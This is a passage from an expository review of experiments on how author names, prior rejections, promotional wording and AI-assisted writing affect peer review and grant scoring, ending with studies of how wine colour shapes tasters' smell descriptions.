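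One paper also cannot show that the reviewers were wrong, because Smith did co-write it, and papers by Nobel laureates may be better than average. To find out whether a name helps reviewers make better judgments, a researcher needs many papers and some later measure of their quality.

The effect on unknown authors may also be smaller in ordinary peer review, where the invitation usually names the authors. Huber and colleagues also sent some invitations of this kind. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were less harsh than reviewers who learned it later. With these reviewers, Inoua's disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

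### Other papers and other names

Okike and colleagues ran a similar experiment at an orthopedic journal in 2016. They wrote a fake manuscript with five subtle errors and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, against 68% of those who did not. The 95% interval for this 19-point difference is about 4 to 34 points.

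Reviewers who saw the author names found about as many errors as those who didn't, so the names do not seem to have made them read less carefully. But they rated the methods higher, and may have been readier to forgive the errors they found.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. Almost every paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Tomkins and colleagues tried to predict whether a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance, using the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality. For a given blind score, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 raises a 50% chance to 68%.

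These estimates may reflect differences in the reviewers' interests as well as in what they saw. Reviewers chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw the names favored papers from top universities and companies.

The other problem is that blind scores measure quality imprecisely. Suppose papers from top companies really are better and all reviewers judge quality alone. A blind reviewer sometimes underrates a good paper, so knowing it came from a top company would still help predict what other reviewers thought of it. The blind reviewers' scores correlated at 0.38, which gives the average of two scores a reliability of about 0.55. Nearly half of a real difference in quality could therefore appear in the analysis as an effect of the name. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a later study, also refers readers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

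*Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that resembled the one by Huber and colleagues but varied the author's country and institution. The experiment covered six disciplines, from astronomy to public health, and the evidence for a bias was inconclusive.

### A conference with two kinds of reviewer

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in late 2019 at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. Uchida randomly divided 245 reviewers into a blind and a non-blind group, then assigned each of 657 submissions at random to two reviewers from each group. All reviewers read a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary, and gave each submission a score from 1 to 10. The non-blind reviewers also saw the authors' names and knew which author would present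 the work, but had to infer the authors' institutions and career stages from the names.

Both groups judged the same submissions. If students' submissions were simply weaker, students would score equally far behind other applicants in both groups. Any change in the gap must come from the names:

| Gap in average score | With names | Without names | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-students over students | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.35 | 0.07 |
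| Top-20 institutions over others | 0.79 | 0.54 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Male over female applicants | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Male over female lead researchers | 0.28 | 0.31 | +0.04 | 0.77 |

Blinding reduced the gap between students and other applicants by over 60% (a little under 0.2 SD) and the gap between institutions by around 30%. Uchida tested four gaps, and with p-values adjusted for that, even the result for students just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for institutions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Blinding had no detectable effect on either gender gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

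Students scored almost the same with their names shown (5.73) as with them hidden (5.74), while non-students fell from 6.26 to 5.92 when their names were hidden. These scores don't establish that names helped non-students without hurting students, because blinding may have made reviewers stricter with everyone, which would have hidden a penalty for students' names. The conference had a limited number of places, so the gap between the two groups matters more than the scores themselves.

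Uchida then calculated which submissions the conference would have accepted if it had used only the blind reviewers' scores or only the non-blind reviewers' scores. At the actual acceptance rate of 61%, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than similar non-students under non-blind review, and 1 point less likely under blind review. Blinding would have hardly changed the gap between institutions, because names mostly affected submissions well above the acceptance threshold. At an acceptance rate of 30%, it would have cut the gap between institutions from 17 points to 7.

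Blind review would have rejected about 30% of the submissions that non-blind reviewers would have accepted. Uchida attributes 25 of those 30 percentage points to differences between individual reviewers, which would have changed many decisions even if both groups had seen the names. For a typical author, which reviewers a paper got therefore mattered more than whether they saw the author's name.

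### Testing whether a name is an informative cue

Researchers at top institutions may do better work, in which case a reviewer who ignores their names could lose information. Uchida tested this by counting each submission's citations five years later. The test asks whether two submissions with equally good content went on to get different numbers of citations depending on who wrote them. In simplified form:

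citations = a + b × (quality of content) + c × (1 if the applicant is a student, otherwise 0)

If c is zero, a reviewer who has already judged the content learns nothing more about future citations from knowing that the applicant is a student. Uchida uses the blind scores to measure content quality, since blind reviewers had only the content to judge.

A single blind score is noisy, which would cause the same problem as in the analysis by Tomkins and colleagues. Uchida's solution is to use one blind reviewer's score to predict the other's and to put the predicted score into the equation. This works because the two reviewers make their errors independently, so whatever their scores have in common should come from the submission. The results, with intervals that follow from the paper's standard errors, were:

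| Applicant | Difference in citations | Difference for equal content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | −3.3 | −0.5 | −8.3 to 7.3 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | −12.1 | −2.3 | −12.2 to 7.6 |
| Woman | −12.3 | −11.4 | −18.8 to −4.0 |

Submissions from lower-ranked institutions got about 12 fewer citations, but most of this difference disappears when the content is equally good. Reviewers could see which work was better from the summary, so they had little need for the institution's name. Students' submissions got about as many citations as others. With equally good content, they were 8 percentage points more likely to be published, so if student status was informative at all, it may have been a point in the student's favor.

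Gender is the exception. Women's work got fewer citations than men's work with equally good content, yet reviewers who saw the applicants' names did not clearly give women lower scores. A committee that wanted only to maximize citations could have used gender as a cue. But Uchida points out that citations may reflect bias. If researchers are less inclined to cite women, a woman's name will predict fewer citations however good her work is. The test can show only that a cue predicts citations, the chosen measure of quality.

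Uchida also compared how well blind and non-blind scores predicted citations. For both kinds of reviewer, a submission ranked ten percentile points higher ended up 2.6 points higher in the citation ranking, on average. The best estimate is that choosing submissions by blind rather than non-blind scores made almost no difference to their average citations. The interval includes a loss of up to about 5 citations, or about a fifth of the average submission's 26.

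### Why reviewers marked students down

In a second experiment at the same conference in 2024, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected of each submission. When they saw the names, they predicted about 5 fewer citations for students' work than for equally good work by others. The true difference in the first experiment was 0.5, so reviewers may have been too pessimistic about students' work, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.33).

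Reviewers' expectations about the talks explain more of the gap. They expected students' talks to be 0.31 points less engaging on a five-point scale, and submissions tended to score 0.69 points higher for each extra point on that scale. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.21 points of the 0.28-point gap between students and others with equal content.

A conference might reasonably want engaging speakers, and reviewers can learn little from the two-page summary about how well someone speaks. Names could help them judge this, but Uchida has no ratings of the talks and so cannot check whether the reviewers were right. The case for blinding is stronger at journals because their authors don't give talks.

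Reviewers' expectations explain none of the gap between institutions. Uchida suggests that reviewers may simply prefer people from top universities, but the gap that remained after allowing for content was only 0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.18, so there may be little to explain.

### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

A paper's submission history can also serve as a label. Some machine-learning conferences have asked authors to declare whether another conference had rejected their paper, so that reviewers can check what has changed. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this information biases inexperienced reviewers.

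Stelmakh and colleagues recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities. The participants were competing to become reviewers for the ICML conference, as they believed, but they were not told that the experiment had a second purpose. Each participant reviewed one of 19 papers, which had a short checklist on the first page. For a random half of the participants, the checklist included a statement that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper.

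The 65 reviewers who saw this statement gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the 68 who did not (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30, p = 0.036). Stelmakh and colleagues convert this to an effect size of 0.17, but they divide by the largest SD the scale allows. With an SD close to 2 points, as at Cosyne, the effect would be nearer 0.4 SD. The effect is also uncertain, because another of their measures, based only on which of two reviews was more positive, had an interval consistent with no effect.

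The label lowered ratings of technical quality by 0.46 points and clarity by 0.44, both on five-point scales. The drop in clarity ratings is more surprising, because reviewers can judge clarity by reading the paper, and an earlier rejection should add little to that judgment.

An earlier rejection is probably a real but weak indicator of a paper's overall quality. NeurIPS once sent some submissions to two committees, and Tomkins and colleagues cite estimates that a repeat of the process would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted the first time. Many good papers therefore get rejected by chance, and they are more likely to be rejected again if the next reviewers hold the first rejection against them.

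The experiment does not show whether experienced reviewers would react the same way, but novices are a large part of the reviewing pool. Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior people who had volunteered. They suggest that conferences could hide a paper's history at first, so that reviewers form their own opinion before checking whether the authors had dealt with earlier criticism.

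### Reviewers who can guess the author

Hiding authors' names is harder than hiding a label in a blind wine tasting, because a paper's topic and references can reveal who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when an author had at least 100 earlier publications. Blinding may therefore be least effective for authors whose names help them most.

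At Cosyne, this does not seem to have been a serious problem. Blind reviewers who guessed an author were usually wrong, although guessing was optional. Uchida found similar results after excluding correct guesses, and also when using only the 83% of submissions that were not available online. But Cosyne's applicants mostly present early work. In fields where researchers post finished papers before submitting them, a reviewer can find the authors by searching for the title. Huber and colleagues think blinding is still worthwhile in such fields, because it lets reviewers choose not to learn the authors' names.

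Leaks of authors' identities may help explain why blinding had only a small effect in one of the oldest experiments. In the late 1980s, Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to blind or non-blind review. By Uchida's calculation, authors from top-20 institutions had an acceptance rate 13.5 percentage points higher than others under non-blind review and 11.5 points higher under blind review. The gap under blind review could also exist because their papers were better. The journal's publisher gave up blind review in 2011, partly because it was hard to keep authors anonymous.

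Even when reviewers are blinded, the editors who make the final decision may still see authors' names. *Functional Ecology*, a journal of the British Ecological Society, randomly assigned submissions to blind or non-blind review for three years. According to the society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*, reviewers who knew the authors' identities favored papers from richer countries and from countries with higher English proficiency. Blinding reduced this bias but did not affect gender differences. *Editors Are Biased Too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the data and argues that the journal should hide authors' names from editors as well.

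Editors do not always favor prestigious authors, however. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the area chairs who make the decisions can see authors' names. Chen and colleagues compared similar borderline papers there and found that, among papers with similar ratings, those from high-ranking institutions had slightly lower odds of acceptance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.00). The area chairs may have been correcting for what they saw as the reviewers' bias, but the comparison was not an experiment and the evidence is weak.

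### Optional anonymity

Enforcing anonymity takes work. At IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, about half of manuscripts submitted to journals with compulsory blinding still contained clues to the authors' identities. The company estimated that full enforcement would take 1,878 extra hours of editorial time a year. Redacting a single grant application can take hours. Smith's name persuaded more people to review, so journals might worry that hiding names will put reviewers off. But when the *Finnish Medical Journal* introduced blind review, the share of invitations that led to a review hardly changed (67% before and 66% after), according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

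IOP chose a cheaper approach and encouraged authors to remove their names without checking whether they had. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, studied 156,015 submissions to its 57 journals between 2018 and early 2022. The journals adopted the policy at different times, so Smirnova and colleagues could compare changes at journals that had adopted it with changes over the same months at those that had not. They measured prestige by the first author's citations:

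| First author's citations | Change in positive reviews (points) | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Over 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) |

Only 22% of authors removed their names once the policy applied to them, so these averages include many papers that still showed the author's name. If the policy worked only by making papers anonymous, removing the name raised the chance of acceptance by about 19 percentage points for authors without citations.

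That effect is very large, and there is some reason to doubt it. If reviewers favor prestigious authors, those with the most citations should lose the most from anonymity. Instead, authors in the middle group lost more, even after Smirnova and colleagues allowed for how many in each group had removed their names. The estimates for the top group are imprecise, so this could be due to chance. The researchers also found citation records for only about half of the lead authors. On the other hand, editors saw the names under both systems, and it is reassuring that the policy had no significant effect on their decisions to reject papers without review.

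Optional anonymity could also defeat its own purpose, because if only unknown authors hide their names, reviewers can infer that an unnamed author is probably unknown. McGillivray and De Ranieri (2018), in *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals*, studied 25 journals that let authors choose between blind and non-blind review. Smirnova and colleagues report that 12% of authors chose blind review, with rates of 13% at the least prestigious institutions and 4% at the most prestigious. The journals accepted 25% of the papers under blind review and 44% of the others. The papers under blind review may have been weaker, or reviewers may have taken anonymity as a bad sign.

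At IOP, 19% of the most-cited authors removed their names, so reviewers could infer much less from a missing name. Some of these authors may not have realized that their names were an advantage. If they learn this and start leaving their names on, optional anonymity will protect unknown authors less. Compulsory anonymity avoids the problem because every author's name is removed.

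## Wording and applicant identity in grant review

Journals can try to hide an author's name, but most funders want reviewers to know who the applicant is. A grant pays for work not yet done, so reviewers have to judge whether the applicant can carry out the plan. They also have no final results to check, so the wording of a proposal may influence them more than the wording of a finished paper would.

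### How a panel reaches a score

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, scores applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* and its *Reviewer Guide* describe the usual steps:

1. Three assigned reviewers read the application, write critiques, and give it a preliminary overall score and scores for separate criteria.
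2. The panel discusses roughly the better-scoring half of its applications.
3. The assigned reviewers announce their scores and explain them. The first has three or four minutes.
4. All panel members give a final overall score, and NIH averages these scores.

Some NIH institutes used to publish a funding line, a score that an application normally had to beat to get a grant.

Presentation can sway the three assigned reviewers as they read an application. The other panel members hear those reviewers' opinions before voting, so averaging the panel's scores removes less error than averaging independent scores would. If all three assigned reviewers dislike an application's style, the panel may never discuss it.

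NIH is changing how it reviews and funds applications. To cope with record numbers of them, panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications for the January 2027 round, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Applications in the middle third can still win funding without a discussion. For the January 2026 round, NIH (2025) introduced a strategy that ended funding lines. Institute directors now weigh the reviews alongside factors such as health priorities and career stage.

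NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) proposes replacing the reported overall score with three categories: the top 25%, the next 25%, and applications that the panel did not discuss. Reviewers would score as before, so any effects of presentation on their scores would remain. Staff choosing within a category would have to rely more on the written critiques and their own judgment, and they would know who the applicants were.

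### Promotional words

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, counted promotional words in funded and rejected proposals. They took the 139 words, such as "unique," "crucial" and "groundbreaking," from an existing list. They studied 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They also studied 2,649 proposals to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), another American public funder, all from one university. The median proposal contained about one promotional word per hundred words.

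Funded proposals contained more promotional words. The main analysis controlled for the applicant's age, gender and earlier publications, citations and grants, and for the proposal's length, readability, requested budget, program and year. One more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The coefficient for NIH and NSF implies odds about 34% higher.

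According to the article, promotional language can also double the chance of funding, but this takes more than one extra promotional word per hundred. At the foundation, the predicted chance is 14.8% for a proposal with one such word per hundred. By the same formula, it is about 11% with none and 20% with two.

This doesn't show that adding such words would help an applicant. The list includes "largest," "first," "international," "experienced" and "reproducible," which can all be factual. A team with the largest dataset in its field can truthfully say so, and a reviewer can reasonably give it credit for the dataset. The controls cover the applicant's record and the form of the proposal, but not how good the idea is.

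Peng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by replacing promotional words with neutral synonyms, so that a "revolutionary" innovation became a "different" one. They compared the versions using a language model trained to rate how positive a sentence sounds. The model rated about nine in ten NIH and NSF proposals as less positive when every promotional word was replaced. This result is nearly true by definition, and it does not show how a reviewer would score the proposals.

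When Peng and colleagues used both tone and the share of promotional words to predict funding, only the promotional words predicted it. This is slight evidence against the idea that a positive tone persuades reviewers. They call for direct causal tests. Their swapped proposals would be a good start for a matched-version experiment with human reviewers, but phrases like "a necessary need" would have to be fixed first.

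Promotional words might be an informative cue. Proposals that used more of them cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. These proposals also led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for proposals with one promotional word per hundred and 8.6 for those with two.

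But reviewers do not seem to have used these words to find novel ideas, because novelty did not predict funding. The journals' editors may also have liked the same style as the funders. Peng and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to papers, and the surgeons who judged rewritten abstracts rated the promotional versions lowest.

### Proposals written with AI

AI can produce this sort of language in seconds. The best evidence on how AI-assisted proposals fare is *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained about 1,600 confidential NSF submissions and 4,100 NIH submissions from two American universities. They estimated the share of AI-modified sentences in each abstract from its word frequencies, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did for preprints. The words that most distinguished AI text were evaluative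 and elaborative.

Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher from 2023 to 2025. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than one at the 25th. They found no significant association at NSF, but they had less than half as many proposals there and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

This may not be a presentation effect, because the AI-assisted proposals also seem to have contained different ideas. They were closer in meaning to projects the same agency funded the year before. To check whether AI wording alone could produce this similarity, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, so the difference probably lies in the projects.

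Researchers may use AI more when they propose safer projects, or AI may steer them toward such projects. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Qian speculates that NIH reviewers favor incremental work that promises several publications, and that AI helps proposals fit this template. AI-assisted NIH grants led to about 5% more papers, but no significant increase in highly cited ones.

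The NIH result can be reconciled with the evidence from *Organization Science*, where papers with heavily AI-written abstracts did much worse, because most of the grant abstracts contained little AI text. One group had almost none, and another had it in around 10–15% of sentences. At the journal, papers with AI scores of 15–30% did slightly better than those with the lowest scores. The two detectors measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but both sets of results are consistent with light AI use being harmless or somewhat helpful.

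Larger datasets cannot show whether AI editing affects funding decisions if they leave out rejected proposals. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, examined 221,425 abstracts from NIH, NSF and the British public funder UKRI, but all of them had won funding. No published experiment seems to have given panels the same proposal with and without AI editing.

AI could also affect panels by increasing the number of polished proposals. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* quotes Rees, lead author of a study of this problem, who thinks AI undermines funders' claim to distinguish excellent ideas from merely good ones. NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round even before the small-business deadlines. The previous record was 33,640, though NIH's notice does not attribute the increase to AI. In July 2025,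 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work. Nobody has published a test of how this rule affects scores.

### Wording in anonymous proposals

Reviewers who can't see an applicant's name can still see how the applicant writes. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied how this can affect reviews in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, using a Gates Foundation program that hid applicants' identities from reviewers. They had the scores and funding decisions for 6,794 applications by researchers in the United States from 2008 to 2017, according to the World Bank's *Gender bias and getting grants*.

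Women received lower scores than men, even though reviewers did not know who had written each proposal. The topic, the applicant's earlier record and the reviewers' characteristics did not explain the gap, but it was no longer significant after Kolev and colleagues controlled for the words in the title and description. Men used more broad words, which appeared at similar rates in proposals on every topic, while women used more narrow words, which were concentrated in particular topics. Reviewers scored proposals with broad words higher and those with narrow words lower.

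The favored wording did not predict better research afterwards. If anything, winning a grant was associated with a larger increase in later scientific output for women than for men. Broad wording therefore does not seem to have been a useful guide for reviewers, at least if later output measures what the foundation wanted.

Blinding can stop reviewers from penalizing a woman's name, but they can still penalize a writing style that women use more often. It is less certain that the style itself lowered the scores. Applicants who use narrow terms may be proposing narrower projects, which reviewers looking for bold ideas might mark down however they were worded. To separate the effects of wording and content, a researcher would need to describe the same projects in both broad and narrow terms.

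A gender gap that remains under blind review can also have other causes. *Does double-blind peer review effectively correct for gender disparities in research funding?* examines more than 2,000 applications to a double-blind scheme run by the Villum Foundation in Denmark. It also reports small gender differences, but attributes them to the gender composition of different applicant groups.

### The NIH redaction experiment

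A 2011 study found that between 2000 and 2006, Black applicants' chance of winning NIH funding was 55% of white applicants' chance. NIH responded with an experiment that Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) report in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*. They used 1,200 applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant, that panels had already reviewed in 2014 and 2015:

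- 400 came from Black applicants, nearly 80% of all such applications in those years.
- 400 came from white applicants and matched the first group on the original preliminary score and seven other features, including field, gender, career stage and the institution's NIH funding.
- 400 were a random selection from white applicants.

Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. Six new reviewers then judged each one, three at random seeing the original and three the redacted copy. They worked alone and in writing, without a panel discussion. They knew that the study was about anonymity, but not how many applicants of each race it included. Lower scores are better:

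| Applicants | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | +0.04 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | +0.16 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.25 |

Redaction reduced the score gap between Black and white applicants by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 SD in the matched comparison. The gap shrank because white applicants' scores worsened, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed.

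The size of the reduction is uncertain. In the matched comparison, the main planned analysis, the estimated reduction is 0.12 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.29 to an increase of 0.05 (p = 0.17). The comparison with the random group showed a statistically significant reduction, but it was not part of the registered plan. It also used the same 400 applications from Black scientists, so it is not a separate replication.

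The matched white group's lead in the original format is not clear evidence of bias either. The two groups had nearly identical scores in their first NIH review (4.34 and 4.35), but white applicants as a whole had done better, with an average of 3.94 in the random group. The white applicants matched at scores near 4.35 would therefore have included many whose first reviewers had been unusually harsh. As with the worse-written papers in the editing experiment, their scores would tend to improve with new readers. This regression to the mean affects the gap in both formats, so it cannot explain why redaction changed the scores.

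### What reviewers guessed

After scoring each application, reviewers guessed who had written it. They identified Black applicants as Black 58% of the time with the original application and 28% with the redacted copy. For white applicants, correct guesses fell only from 93% to 87%. In 22% of reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the applicant or research group.

Nakamura and colleagues also report that reviewers of redacted applications identified race correctly 70% of the time. Redaction was more effective than that figure suggests, because a reviewer who always guessed "white" would have been right about 67% of the applicants. The results also changed little when the researchers excluded reviewers who had identified the applicant.

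These guesses make it less likely that reviewers were marking applicants down simply for being Black. Redaction halved the share of reviewers who thought a Black applicant was Black, yet the scores did not improve. Researchers also gave 48 funded NIH proposals invented names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, then had several hundred scientists review them. They found no bias by race or gender, according to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*. But all 48 proposals had already won funding, and the invented names had no reputations attached.

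### Lost reputation or damaged text

White applicants may have lost points because redaction hid their reputations. Nakamura and colleagues call the benefit of a good reputation a halo effect, a tendency to rate work higher because of a good general impression of the applicant. Vernon Smith's name had such an effect on reviewers of his finance paper. White applicants are more likely to be established scientists at well-funded institutions, so they would lose more when reviewers don't know who applied.

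The other explanation is that redaction damaged the applications. The applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were, and a leading expert on a technique might have relied on their name instead of giving details of the method. Deleting the name would then leave a gap in the argument. Under NIH's criteria, reviewers also had to consider the investigators and their institution. About 28% of those who read redacted applications disagreed that reviewers can judge anonymized applications fairly and competently.

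The experiment offers some evidence on the second explanation. Reviewers rated how well written each application was and whether it let them reach informed conclusions. When Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for these ratings and for reviewers' guesses about the applicant, the average loss from redaction fell from 0.14 points to 0.02. Redacted applications may therefore have scored worse partly because they were harder to follow.

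Even then, redaction worsened the scores of white applicants in the random group by about 0.24 points more than those of Black applicants. A general loss of clarity does not explain this difference, unless the ratings failed to capture what the white applicants' proposals had lost. Reviewers also gave the ratings after scoring the application, so a low opinion of the science could have lowered the ratings.

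Whether permanent blinding would keep the gap smaller depends on why redaction narrowed it. It should if redaction removed a halo effect, but if redaction damaged the text, applicants would learn to write for anonymous review and the benefit would disappear. Taffe (2021) emphasizes in *Blinding peer review* that concealing identity only partially closed the gap. The experiment also measured preliminary scores rather than funding decisions.

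### Anonymity that applicants build in

Redaction took two to eight hours per application, and checking took another two to four. At that rate, redacting and checking 35,000 applications for a single NIH round would take 140,000 to 420,000 hours. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that NIH cannot redact applications on the scale it needs.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest having applicants redact their own proposals, or having reviewers judge the science before they see who would carry it out, but they did not test either approach. Both would let applicants write for a reader who does not know them, which should avoid most of the damage that redaction does to the text. The second would still let reviewers check the applicant's expertise. A funder could test these approaches by asking each applicant for a named and an anonymous version and randomly assigning reviewers to one of them.

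### Format rules and separate scores

Funders standardise much of a proposal's appearance. NIH sets a minimum font size and margins, and limits the research plan of an R01 to 12 pages. These rules stop applicants from gaining an advantage by writing more, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make scores fairer. Peng and colleagues found that length and readability had little or no relation to funding. That could be because the limits work or because these features never mattered much.

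A page limit doesn't stop applicants from using promotional words, since "revolutionary" takes up little more space than "different." A funder could use software to replace such words before review, but doing so would also remove facts, such as which dataset is the largest.

Scoring several criteria separately might keep a good impression of the applicant from spreading to the science. For years, NIH had reviewers score significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment separately. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, found that these scores completely account for the racial gap in overall scores. Reviewers therefore did not add a further penalty when they combined the criteria, but the gap was already present in the separate scores, so scoring separately had not eliminated it. The finding does not show whether those scores were biased or reflected real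 differences between the applications.

### The NIH framework of 2025

NIH changed the criteria for applications due from January 25, 2025, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* groups the five old criteria into three factors:

| Factor | Old criteria | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance, innovation | 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | 1 to 9 |
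| Expertise and resources | Investigators, environment | Sufficient or not |

Reviewers who find the expertise or resources insufficient must explain why. A famous scientist and a competent newcomer should now get the same rating on the third factor if both can do the work, whereas the famous scientist could get a better score under the old system.

But reviewers still see the applicant's name while they rate importance and rigor, so a halo effect could influence both scores. They also consider all three factors when they give the overall score.

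The framework might even give wording more influence. In its guide for reviewers, NIH calls importance the main driver of the overall score, and many promotional words, such as "critical," "urgent," "transformative" and "unmet," are claims about importance. Reviewers can check a method more easily than such a claim.

NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) describes how the agency trained its staff in the new criteria and had them brief reviewers before the first meetings. The follow-up, *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026), presents interviews with panel chairs about their impressions. There seems to be no published test of whether the framework has reduced the effect of reputation.

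Researchers could test the framework by giving reviewers the same applications with either the old form or the new one, and with applicants' names either shown or hidden. If the framework works, hiding the names should change the scores less on the new form. Comparing scores from before and after 2025 would not be a good test, because NIH has also changed how many applications panels discuss and how it makes funding decisions, and the number of applications has grown.

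## Wine colour and what experts smell

Dyeing a white wine red barely changes its smell, whereas rewording a grant proposal may also change its content, so wine allows a cleaner test of presentation. In the best-known test, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001, *The Color of Odors*) gave wine students a white wine dyed red, and the students matched it with the smells of red wine. People who retell the study often wrongly call the students experts and say the task was to tell red wine from white.

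### Sorting words into red and white

Morrot and colleagues first analyzed four collections of 2,000 to 7,000 tasting notes each, written by wine journalists and a winemaker, using software that groups words by how often they occur together. In every collection, the clearest division was between red-wine and white-wine vocabulary. One French critic used "honey," "lemon" and "grapefruit" only in the white-wine vocabulary, while 87% of his uses of "raspberry" and 84% of his uses of "cherry" were in the red-wine vocabulary. Most of the smell words named things of roughly the same color as the wine.

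This could mean that colour influences the choice of words, or that red wines smell more of raspberries. To find out, the researchers recruited 54 undergraduates in oenology, the science of winemaking, at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, each student smelled and tasted a white and a red Bordeaux in clear glasses and listed words for the wines' smells. For each word, the student then chose the wine in which that smell was stronger, so "spice" could be a red-wine word for one student and a white-wine word for another.

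A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, without their earlier choices. They also got two glasses of the white wine, one of them dyed red with grape pigment. For each word, they again chose the glass in which that smell was stronger. They mostly assigned their red-wine words, such as blackcurrant and raspberry, to the dyed wine, and their white-wine words, such as lychee and citrus, to the undyed one.

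### What the students were not asked

The students did not write a new description of the dyed wine, and nobody asked them whether it was red or white or how good it was. They were not established professionals, although Russo's article for the Italian wine and food publisher Gambero Rosso, *Visual cues can be deceptive* (2024), calls them experts. The professionals in the study were the people whose tasting notes the software analysed. Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise*, add that the experiment had no novices for comparison and that the experiment's paper gives no statistical tests of the tasting results.

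They also object to the forced choice. The two glasses held the same wine, but the students could not answer "both equally" or "neither." A student who smelled no difference still had to assign "raspberry" to one glass, and colour was a reasonable way to break the tie. A forced choice is also a poor measure of the size of an effect, because a student would give the same answer whether the raspberry smell seemed slightly or much stronger in one glass.

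The dye may have slightly affected the wine's smell or taste. To test this, 50 other people tried to pick the odd one out from sets of three opaque glasses containing dyed and undyed wine. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, when guessing would give about 100. Morrot and colleagues took this as no significant difference, but if the attempts were independent, guessing would produce 120 or more successes less than 1% of the time. Participants who detected a difference in about 10% of attempts and guessed in the rest would succeed about 120 times. They tasted the wine as well as smelling it, so any difference may have been in the taste. It also seems too faint to explain why the students' choices followed the colour so closely.

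In a later experiment, reported in the conference poster *How to transform the odor of a white wine* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022), people rated how strong each smell was instead of making a forced choice. They still rated red-wine smells as stronger in a white wine dyed red than in the same wine undyed, so the effect does not depend entirely on the forced choice.

### Experts and novices

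In *The Nose Knows*, Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003) tested 29 New Zealand wine experts, about half of them winemakers or grape growers, and 23 social drinkers. Each person smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each. They then rated several wines on all four words, using a 100-point scale from "absent" to "extreme". The wines included the Chardonnay, the same Chardonnay dyed red, and the Pinot Noir, each in both clear and opaque glasses.

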